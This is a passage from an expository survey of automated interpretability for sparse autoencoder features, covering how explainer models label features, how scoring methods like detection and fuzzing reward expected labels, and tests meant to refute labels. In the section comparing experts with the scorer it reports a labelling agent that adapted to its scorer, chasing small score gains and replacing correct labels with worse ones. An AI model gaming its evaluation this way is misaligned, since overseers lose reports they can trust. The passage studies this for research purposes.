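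To measure agreement, the tool splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each phrase scores 1 if all three explainers contributed to its group, 0.5 if two did, and 0 if only one did. The consensus score is the average of these scores, weighted so that an explainer that writes more has no extra influence.

Three interpretability researchers used the tool to sort all 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B into five categories. Each examined a small number by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

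| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels capture the pattern that the examples share | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
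| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, the explainers' omissions affect only 5% to 9% of features, and most failures come from the SAE. However, the small categories are based on few hand-assigned labels, as the experts together assigned "missed syntax" 13 times and "missed context" 7 times. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, using a measure that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1. The experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set also isn't independent of language models, because the author who settled its categories consulted a model's written reasons. Kim and colleagues call the attribution of individual features unreliable, particularly between missed syntax and missed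 context.

The largest category of failure is noisy features, those in which human experts found no coherent pattern after looking at about 20 passages. A feature with a consistent role that people don't recognise would look the same to these experts as one that responds at random. Some of the roughly 7,000 noisy features may therefore be unfamiliar to people rather than faulty, but the study doesn't show how many.

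The experts probably shared some of the explainers' habits. One remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, which would make the "missed syntax" category too small. Another read the explainers' shared phrases before looking at the examples. When the shared phrase for one feature was "missing", this expert at first found few matches and marked the labels as inadequate, then accepted them after noticing wordings such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other judgements in this way, and Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion. The two experts who formed their own view first didn't show this tendency. But the shared phrase may have helped the expert see a real pattern.

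### Agreement between explainers with the same prior

Kim and colleagues warn that agreement among explainers may reflect shared biases. In the worked example, three independent batches of evidence were enough to overturn the expected label. But if three explainers with the same prior all read the first batch, each would prefer the expected label by 10 to 1, so they would unanimously choose the wrong label.

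Published studies often use closely related language models to write labels. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists 16 studies that describe parts of language models in words. Language models wrote the descriptions in 14 of these studies, and 10 of those 14 used a GPT-4-family model.

Models from different companies can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that this was more common among more accurate models. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority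 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These tests mostly had a fixed set of answers, so some agreement on errors would arise by chance. Labels are open-ended, so agreement on a particular wrong label is less likely to be accidental. Such agreement makes a shared cause more probable, but that cause could be either the feature or the training text the explainers have in common.

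### Training a model to explain its own features

When several labels fit the examples equally well, an explainer that reads only the examples can use only its prior to choose between them. An explainer with access to the feature itself might do better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that models trained to explain their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained on the same task.

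The researchers turned each feature's direction into an artificial token, inserted it into a question about what the feature means, and trained the explainer to answer with the feature's label. The explainer received no text that activated the feature. They then tested it on 1,550 features of Llama 3.1 8B held out of training. A scorer predicted each feature's activity from its new label, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the recorded activity.

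Llama 3.1 8B reached a correlation of 0.45 when explaining its own SAE features, while Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another company, reached 0.41 on the same features. The gap was much wider when they explained Llama 3.1 8B's whole internal activity instead of single features, at 0.50 against 0.21. How well one model explains another seems to depend on how similar their internal activity is. Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative, did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.40 on SAE features, but 0.45 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' internal spaces.

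The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and automatically written labels for them. These labels scored 0.43, slightly below the explainer trained on them. When Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a judge model gave the new label no credit, they traced 43.5% to poor Neuronpedia labels and only about 27% to real mistakes by the explainer. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia described it as technical computing terms, while the trained explainer correctly described it as phrases that compare or contrast.

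A trained explainer can outperform its training labels because some of their mistakes are random. It learns to predict a label from a direction, so it can't learn mistakes that have no relation to the direction. But if the original labels consistently contained the same mistake, such as naming the most common word when a feature responded to spelling, training would reward the explainer for repeating it. The scorer may not reveal this, because Li and colleagues trained it with Neuronpedia labels too. The result shows that the explainer can remove some of the noise in its labels, but it is weak evidence that it can remove a shared bias toward expected explanations.

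Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using interventions to determine the right answers. While a model completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a sentence about Rome. They trained explainers to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. In predicting Qwen's outputs, Qwen was fully correct 64% of the time and Llama 54%. In predicting Llama's, Llama was fully correct 49% of the time and Qwen 42%. The right answers don't depend on anyone's view of what a feature should mean, so these results are better evidence of privileged access than the labels are.

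The advantage did not hold in a further test, where explainers predicted how a model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen was right about Llama 33% of the time, while Llama was right about itself only 18% of the time.

An explainer may also receive a model's internal activity and still answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained a model on biographies of invented people, which included their home countries and favourite foods. A second model then received the first model's activity and answered questions about these people. When the details matched what the names suggested, one method gave the right country 72% of the time. When the first model had learned details shuffled among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the second model's answers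 fitted the original, stereotyped details better than the shuffled ones. With invented countries and foods, accuracy was zero.

Here the prior almost completely overrode the evidence. The comparison with feature labels is imperfect because the questions concerned facts about people, which may have been hard to recover by any method. In a related version of the test, a simple classifier trained on the first model's activity was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

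### Labels written from directions alone

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models to write labels without being given any text that activates the feature. They added a feature's direction to a Gemma 3 model's activity at one layer while the model processed a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". They trained the later layers to complete the prompt with the feature's label. The trained model can label features in a new dictionary for the same layer without another search of a text collection.

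The best version was trained on 48,000 labelled features. Its labels agreed with the existing ones for 52% of a broad sample of new features, and for 80.5% of a smaller sample with especially clear labels. Without this training, the same model's labels agreed 1% to 3% of the time.

The labels again came from Neuronpedia, where explainers had inferred them from top-activating examples. Before using these labels, Meng and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen features from one SAE by hand. For 155 features, they found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the examples. Another 22 had a coherent pattern but an inaccurate label, which left 23 features (11.5%) with both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

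Another language model filtered the labelling model's training data, keeping a feature only if its examples appeared to share a pattern and the label described that pattern specifically. This removes many bad labels. It also removes features whose pattern the filtering model doesn't recognise, so the training set consists of features that already made sense to a language model. The trained model still produces a short, sensible phrase for any other feature, and the phrase may give no sign that the feature is unlike those in the training set.

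The evaluation can't detect inherited mistakes, because the reference labels come from the same source as the training labels and passed through the same kind of filter. The judge also accepted a broader, narrower or directly associated concept as a match. If the reference label for a feature that responds to "coff" was "coffee", the judge would mark "coffee" right and might mark "words beginning with coff" wrong. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness and that their model may inherit errors from its training labels.

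A few of their examples suggest that the trained model can depart usefully from its training labels. Neuronpedia labelled one feature as lasting, enduring or eternal states, but the feature's strongest token was always "forever", and the model answered "forever". For another feature, whose strongest token was always "lively", the model replaced a description of energetic social activities with "lively atmosphere". Both new labels are closer to the token itself. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Inputs written to separate the two labels, like the coffin example for the coffee feature, would be a better test than agreement with Neuronpedia.

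### Measuring interpretability without a label

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) proposed removing the written label. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, even without being able to say how they differ.

In their main test, an evaluator sees five short passages and has to find the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate the feature. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model and were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

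Asking an evaluator to find the intruder among passages that activate a feature removes the advantage that an explainer's prior gives to familiar phrases. A feature can pass even if its pattern is hard to put into words, and nobody has to choose between "coffee" and "coff" as a label. But passing the test doesn't establish what the feature responds to. If four passages mention coffee and the intruder is about railways, an evaluator will easily find the intruder while wrongly believing that the feature represents the drink. This misunderstanding could affect the score only if the intruder were a passage about coffee that doesn't activate the feature, or if one of the four passages mentioned a coffin.

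Paulo and Belrose still treat human judgement as the best available measure, and accept a language model as an evaluator only if its scores correlate strongly with people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met this condition, with a correlation of 0.83, and people usually did better than the model on the same features. Paulo and Belrose call this "good news" because it suggests that language models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see.

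That view is reasonable if the aim is to find features that people can understand, and an elaborate pattern that only a language model reports might not be real. It suits microscope AI less well, because the most valuable features there may be ones people don't yet recognise. A model that correctly identified such a pattern would agree less with people and so score lower as an evaluator. If developers used these scores to choose between SAEs, they would favour dictionaries whose features already look familiar.

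The faster version of the method also came to rely on labels. It uses a small model that compares texts to measure how similar a feature's activating passages are. With the ordinary version of that model, the results correlated only weakly with human scores, at 0.42. Paulo and Belrose raised the correlation to 0.78 by training the small model on about 300 features from another language model, all chosen because their written labels had already scored well.

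## How scoring rewards the expected label

After an explainer writes a label, researchers usually score it automatically and use the scores to choose between labels, explainers and whole SAEs. Like the forward simulation that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, these scores are based on predictions instead of opinions, so they depend on which passages are in the test and how the scorer interprets the label.

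### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring came first. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and then to grade the labels. The scorer reads a label and a passage and predicts the neuron's activity on each token. If *aᵢ* is the recorded activity on token *i*, *sᵢ* is the predicted activity, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages, the score is the correlation

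*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

over all tokens in the test passages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the recorded activity, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relation to it.

Neurons are rarely active, so a few random passages may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement of the paper reports scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons. It also warns that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

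Bills and colleagues worried that one language model might write labels in a code that another model could read but a person couldn't understand. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues checked that people preferred the labels with high scores. This makes such a code less likely, but it doesn't show that the preferred labels are true.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced cheaper tests that treat a label as a rule for sorting passages. In detection, the scorer reads the label and five passages in random order, and says for each whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the scorer says whether every marked token fits the label. A common way to compute either score is balanced accuracy:

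score = ½ × (share of positive examples accepted + share of negative examples rejected)

Detection uses passages that activate the feature as positive examples and passages that don't as negative ones. In fuzzing, the negative examples have the wrong tokens marked. Guessing would score 50%. In the paper's experiments, randomly assigned labels had a median score of 51%, and real ones had medians of about 75%.

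The same label can score well on one test and poorly on another. One feature was active on words such as "is" in certain sentences, and its label described verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because it didn't specify which sentences containing "is" would activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature.

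### A feature for "don't stop"

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a unit found by Bills and colleagues that is active at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high simulation score. It covers the passages where the unit is active (high recall), but also many where it is not (low precision). Gao and colleagues argue that simulation scores depend disproportionately on recall.

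Detection can have the same fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 1,000 passages contain "stop", and that the feature is active on 10 of those and on no others. The label "stop" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. A tester draws the 10 active passages and 10 of the 990 inactive ones at random. Only 30 of the 990 contain "stop", so the 10 drawn include 0.3 of them on average. A scorer that applies the label correctly gets 19.7 of 20 answers right on average, or 98.5%. In about 73% of draws, no inactive passage contains "stop" and the label scores 100%.

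Suppose that another label describes the feature exactly, but its wording is complicated, so the scorer wrongly rejects 2 of the 10 active passages and gets 18 of 20 answers right, or 90%. The first label therefore scores higher, even though it is wrong for three quarters of the passages it covers.

The problem gets worse as features get rarer. Suppose a feature is active on a share *b* of all passages, and a label covers all of them with precision *p*. The label covers *b*/*p* of all passages, so the share of inactive passages that it wrongly covers is

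*f* = *b*(1/*p* − 1) / (1 − *b*)

and its expected detection score is 1 − *f*/2. In the "stop" example, *b* is 0.01 and *f* is about 0.03. An exact label scores lower than "stop" on average as soon as the scorer misses more than 3% of the active passages. If a feature is active on one passage in 10,000, even a label with a precision of 1% has an expected score of 99.5%.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* acknowledges that random passages that don't activate a feature can't show whether it responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, had already called random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. EleutherAI also asked a language model to write sentences from 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the sentences activated the feature, either because the label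 left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor sentences.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used exact text patterns as the correct answers and found that about half of its features had near-perfect labels, while the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees. The paper also points out that if a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and the text collection never contains "Tom" anywhere else, the label "Tom" will get a perfect score no matter which inactive passages are used to test it.

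### High scores without reading the label

A test can also contain clues to its own answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had centred most of the active passages on their most active token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

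Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. The rule still scored 0.880 when the marks in the negative examples were placed at random instead. The result doesn't show that the language models used the clue, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret when a rule that uses no information about the feature scores higher.

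Chen recommends comparing each score with the best rule of this kind, and with the score for labels shuffled between features. On passages cut at random points, one commercial scorer reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real labels therefore contained information about the features, though far less than the fuzzing scores might suggest. Van der Ben and colleagues likewise conclude that choices in the testing procedure account for most of the variation in automated scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even partly random SAEs score 0.87, against 0.90 for trained ones.

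### Experts against the scorer

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from experts with automated ones. They started with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for generating and scoring feature labels. They checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B against five criteria. A label should cover most of the feature's activity, fit into one or two short sentences, remain accurate after a search for exceptions, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed.

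| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Describes inputs when the feature is about the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on days and times for a feature about event announcements |

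The 38% includes more than false labels. The three unclear labels were technically correct, and Delphi doesn't use the output words that would have revealed the seven output features.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model that could look at weaker activations, write sentences to test a hypothesis, steer the model under study, and score its label before revising it. For one feature about recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. In targeted runs on features where Delphi had failed, the agent sometimes wrote better labels. Delphi had labelled one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that it responded to nouns related to television.

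Interpretability researchers also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. They tried to satisfy the five criteria and account for weaker activations. These made up more than 98% of the total and were much noisier than the top ones. The table gives average scores for the 27 features that all three methods labelled. The embedding test measures how well a label matches passages that activate the feature, using a small model that compares texts.

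| Test | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The experts' labels were nearly level on the embedding test but trailed by 18 to 27 percentage points on the two tests in which a language model has to apply the label as a rule. This suggests that the scorer did not apply them well.

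For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also included "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored only 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so a scorer that applied both correctly would accept at least as many active passages with the expert's label. The extra phrases could cause mistakes on inactive passages, but they are much too rare in random text to explain a gap of 38.5 points, so the scorer must have misapplied the expert's label.

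An expert labelled another feature as being about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The label had been accurate in manual tests but scored below chance on both detection and fuzzing. For the feature that predicts words related to applications, the expert's label described the effect on the output and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label described the inputs and scored 85.5%.

As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, it adapted to the scorer and its labels became more like Delphi's. It made little use of steering, because what it learned about outputs didn't improve its scores. On one feature, it tested four theories, then stopped investigating and tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a 2% improvement. In several runs, it found a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring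 result outscored both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the score.

The comparison covers only 27 features from one layer of one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and did all the scoring, so labels in its own style may have been easier for it to apply. There was also no ground truth, and although Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' labels better, they set the criteria themselves.

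They also suggest that the SAE may be limiting the scores. If a feature responds to several unrelated things, no short label can describe it, and every method will do badly. Scores were lower for features whose activity was spread over many tokens. The best labels averaged 91.6% on the five most concentrated features and 76.7% on the five most diffuse. Parkhamchuk and Payne call the experts' low scores weak evidence for such a limit. But the experts averaged only 70.0% on the most concentrated features, where the agent reached 91.6%, so a limit set by the SAE can't explain that gap.

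Human labels don't always score lower than automated ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that human and automated labels scored about the same. EleutherAI pointed out that people aren't always aiming for a high score when they write a label.

### Short labels and expected labels

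The experts' labels scored poorly, which suggests that detection and fuzzing favour short labels that a language model can apply easily, rather than whatever people believe about a feature. A label can be easy to apply without being what people expect. "Tokens that end in 'u'" is short but surprising, and it would score well with a scorer that could check spelling reliably. A label can also be familiar but hard to apply. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, a label similar to "Function words in narrative text" scored only 39% on detection, while "Month names in temporal contexts", which is about as short, scored 95%.

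The experts also based their labels on experiments, and included exceptions that few people would expect. Delphi's "so far" is closer to what somebody would write after a quick look at the top examples. In this case, the expected label scored higher than the better-informed one.

The label that is easiest for the scorer to apply is also the one people expect when an everyday category covers most of a feature's activity and the true description needs qualifications. The scorer learned its categories from human writing, so a word such as "coffee" needs no explanation. Suppose again that 95% of "coff" tokens belong to the word "coffee". On random passages, the label "coffee" would score about 97.5% on detection, because it fits 95% of the active passages and none of the inactive ones. The label "words containing 'coff'" would score 100% if the scorer applied it perfectly, but it would score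 lower than "coffee" if the scorer missed more than 5% of the active passages. A scorer that relies more on meaning than on spelling could easily miss that many.

In the "stop" example, too, the everyday word is easy to apply, and random passages rarely expose its mistakes. An explainer with a human-like prior will tend to propose such a label, and a scorer with a similar prior will tend to accept it. The pressure towards expected labels is therefore indirect, and it is strongest when the expected label is nearly right and its exceptions are rare.

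### An agent scored on plausibility

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced an agent that does get credit for describing outputs. It writes three labels for each feature. The input label describes what activates the feature, the output label describes what the feature promotes, and the functional label explains how the two are connected. In the paper's example, a feature responds to words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely", so its function is to steer text about cats towards affection.

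Each label has its own score. For the input score, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates *A* and *B*, 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*), so a label needs both rates to be high to score well. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature and record which tokens become more or less likely. The label gains credit for covering promoted tokens and loses credit for covering suppressed ones. For the functional score, a language model judges from 1 to 5 whether the evidence supports a coherent relation between inputs and outputs. A plausible but weakly supported relation should get a 3, which is below the pass mark of 4.

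The agent revises labels that fail, for up to ten rounds. Across 250 features, the share that passed all the tests rose from 8% to 80%.

Two researchers then rated how plausible the functional labels were for 40 features, without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. The functional score correlated with their ratings at 0.81 and 0.78, almost as high as the correlation of 0.87 between the two researchers. On whether a label passed, the score matched one researcher's ratings for 38 of the 40 features and the other's for 37.

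This is good evidence that the language model can replace an experienced human judge of plausibility. It can't show that the functional labels are faithful, because the model may rate a false connection as plausible when the researchers also find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to measuring faithfulness by human approval applies here. One feature responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "cruel", and its functional label describes isolation as evoking negative feelings. Most readers would accept this, but they might also accept an explanation that linked "alone" to "peaceful" and "quiet". A useful control would pair the input label of one feature with the output label of another and measure how often the model still rates the relation as plausible.

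A real connection that people don't recognise would also fail. Liu and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", and they classify it as having no established connection between input and output. That is reasonable given the evidence, but the connection might be a pattern in the training text that nobody has noticed. An agent that keeps revising until a relation looks coherent will tend to favour patterns that people already find sensible.

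The input and output scores are less exposed to this problem because they use recorded activity and measured changes in the output. Among 215 features whose input and output labels both passed, 70.7% responded to one thing and promoted something else, a difference that a single label would hide.

Earlier comparisons with human ratings had a similar limitation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, people rated how well 81 labels matched particular passages, and their ratings correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.59. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most human studies check only whether a label matches the inputs that activate a neuron most, which tests recall but not precision. A person shown ten passages containing "don't stop" would probably approve of the label "stop".

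### Tests designed to refute a label

The most direct remedy is to look for passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. If the ten inactive passages in the "stop" example all contained the word, as in "the bus stop", the label "stop" would score 50%. The exact label would still score 90% if the scorer rejected all ten.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) searched for counterexamples to a feature's label among sentences similar to those that activate the feature. They found that existing labels tend to be too broad, and that these similar sentences refute bad labels more effectively. Their explainer writes labels in a structured format with several components and uses the results to revise them, which improved the labels' quality.

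Other researchers find harder test passages by using features similar to the one being labelled. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label on up to 50 random passages where the feature is inactive and, separately, on up to 50 where it is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a test that uses the features whose activity overlaps most with that of the labelled feature. A judge rates how well the label fits passages for the labelled feature and for each similar one. The score is the share of pairs in which the label better fits the labelled feature's passage.

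How well these tests work depends on the kind of similarity they use. The features most similar to a supposed coffee feature might respond to tea or wine, and passages about tea would not reveal that the coffee feature also responds to "coffin". A language model asked to write counterexamples may miss "coffin" too, because it starts from the label and writes about other drinks.

*FADE*, a method that grades labels on four measures, can catch some broad labels by generating text from them. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its label was "belt". Ordinary sentences about belts didn't activate the feature, so the label scored badly on clarity, which measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than random texts do. The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because these use passages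 from a natural text collection. Responsiveness measures whether passages that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all fit the label, and falls when a feature also responds to unrelated things.

*FADE* also examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B from an explainer that developers had trained to get high simulation scores. Many high-scoring labels had low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. *FADE* suggests that the training had improved something close to clarity while neglecting the other two measures. This is similar to the drift in Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, although here the developers trained the explainer itself.

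Generating text to fit a label can also expose plausible mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that had been labelled "third-person singular verbs". Sentences written to fit that label failed to activate the feature, which responded to "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label was true of the examples but much too general. The case was chosen to illustrate the strengths of the paper's own explainer, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

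### Whether high scores predict steering effects

A label that passes all these tests may still say little about what the feature does to the output. Bills and colleagues recognised this and regarded an intervention as the best test of a label. They replaced a neuron's activity with the scorer's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with the change from holding the neuron at its average activity. If *D*ₛ is the average change with the predicted activity and *D*ₘ the change with the average activity, the score is

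1 − *D*ₛ/*D*ₘ

The score equals 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation. This test took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used correlation instead, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. But even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts when the neuron is active.

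*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* separated two claims that a label might imply. One is that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to a concept, and the other is that the neuron carries the concept's influence on the output. Even the highest-scoring of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons did badly in the paper's tests.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an intervention score for SAE features. It measures how much more probability a language model assigns to a feature's label after reading text generated with that feature amplified than after reading ordinary text. Across features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The intervention score used a label describing each feature's effects, while the fuzzing score used one describing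 its inputs. The correlation suggests that features with puzzling inputs often have effects that are easier to describe, not that a better input label makes steering worse. For example, one feature promoted words about reputation, but its inputs had no simple description and its detection score was only 0.6.

A convincing label on a reasoning feature could affect judgements about what a model can do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Some rewritten versions of reasoning texts that strongly activated these features suppressed the activation, and steering with the features barely changed the model's results on the benchmarks tested. It concludes that the features may respond to cues that often accompany reasoning. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language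 Models* (2026), an earlier version of the study, explains why a sparse autoencoder might favour such cues. The same reasoning can take many forms, while a phrase such as "let us reason step by step" is a stable signal that a sparse code can represent with few active features. A detection test on ordinary text would reward the label "reasoning" as long as the cue and the reasoning appeared together.

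Labels that describe outputs can help to choose features for steering. Liu and colleagues took 500 pairs of concepts and features from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and had a language model use their agent's labels and scores to judge whether each feature would steer the target model towards its paired concept. Averaged over different numbers of retained features, steering results were 23.2% better than with no selection, and 30.5% better than with an existing filter based on output scores. These results were based on text the target model produced while being steered, so they measure more than how plausible the labels sounded.

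## Labels that fit an untrained network or many features at once

A randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether labels still fit its features. A label that describes something the network learned should stop fitting, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. If labels fit just as well as before, a good fit cannot show that training taught the network anything.

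### Heat maps from a ruined network

The best-known early test concerned saliency methods, which produce a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of trained classifiers block by block, from the output back to the input, and compared the new heat maps with the originals after each step.

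Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed, as they should if they depend on what the network learned. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, but the signs of the pixel values, which separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it, soon became unrelated to the original signs. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change in signs.

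Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures. The researchers warned of confirmation bias, because a person who sees an object's edges highlighted may take them for the reason behind the classifier's decision.

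Failing the test does not always mean that a method is faulty. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on specially built images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. A fair test therefore needs inputs that a trained network would treat differently from an untrained one.

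### Labels for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before any training
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
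- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network)

As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word was represented by a different vector each time it occurred.

They trained SAEs on all of these networks and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 random features from each SAE, then score the labels using fuzzing and detection. They reported the scores as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5.

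Among the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores separated trained from random networks well when the networks had only one layer. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models with one explainer, but they still found similar scores for trained and random networks after changing the size of the dictionary or, for two of the models, training the SAEs on ten times as much text.

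The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If *pᵢ* is the share of the activity that falls on token *i*, the spread is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

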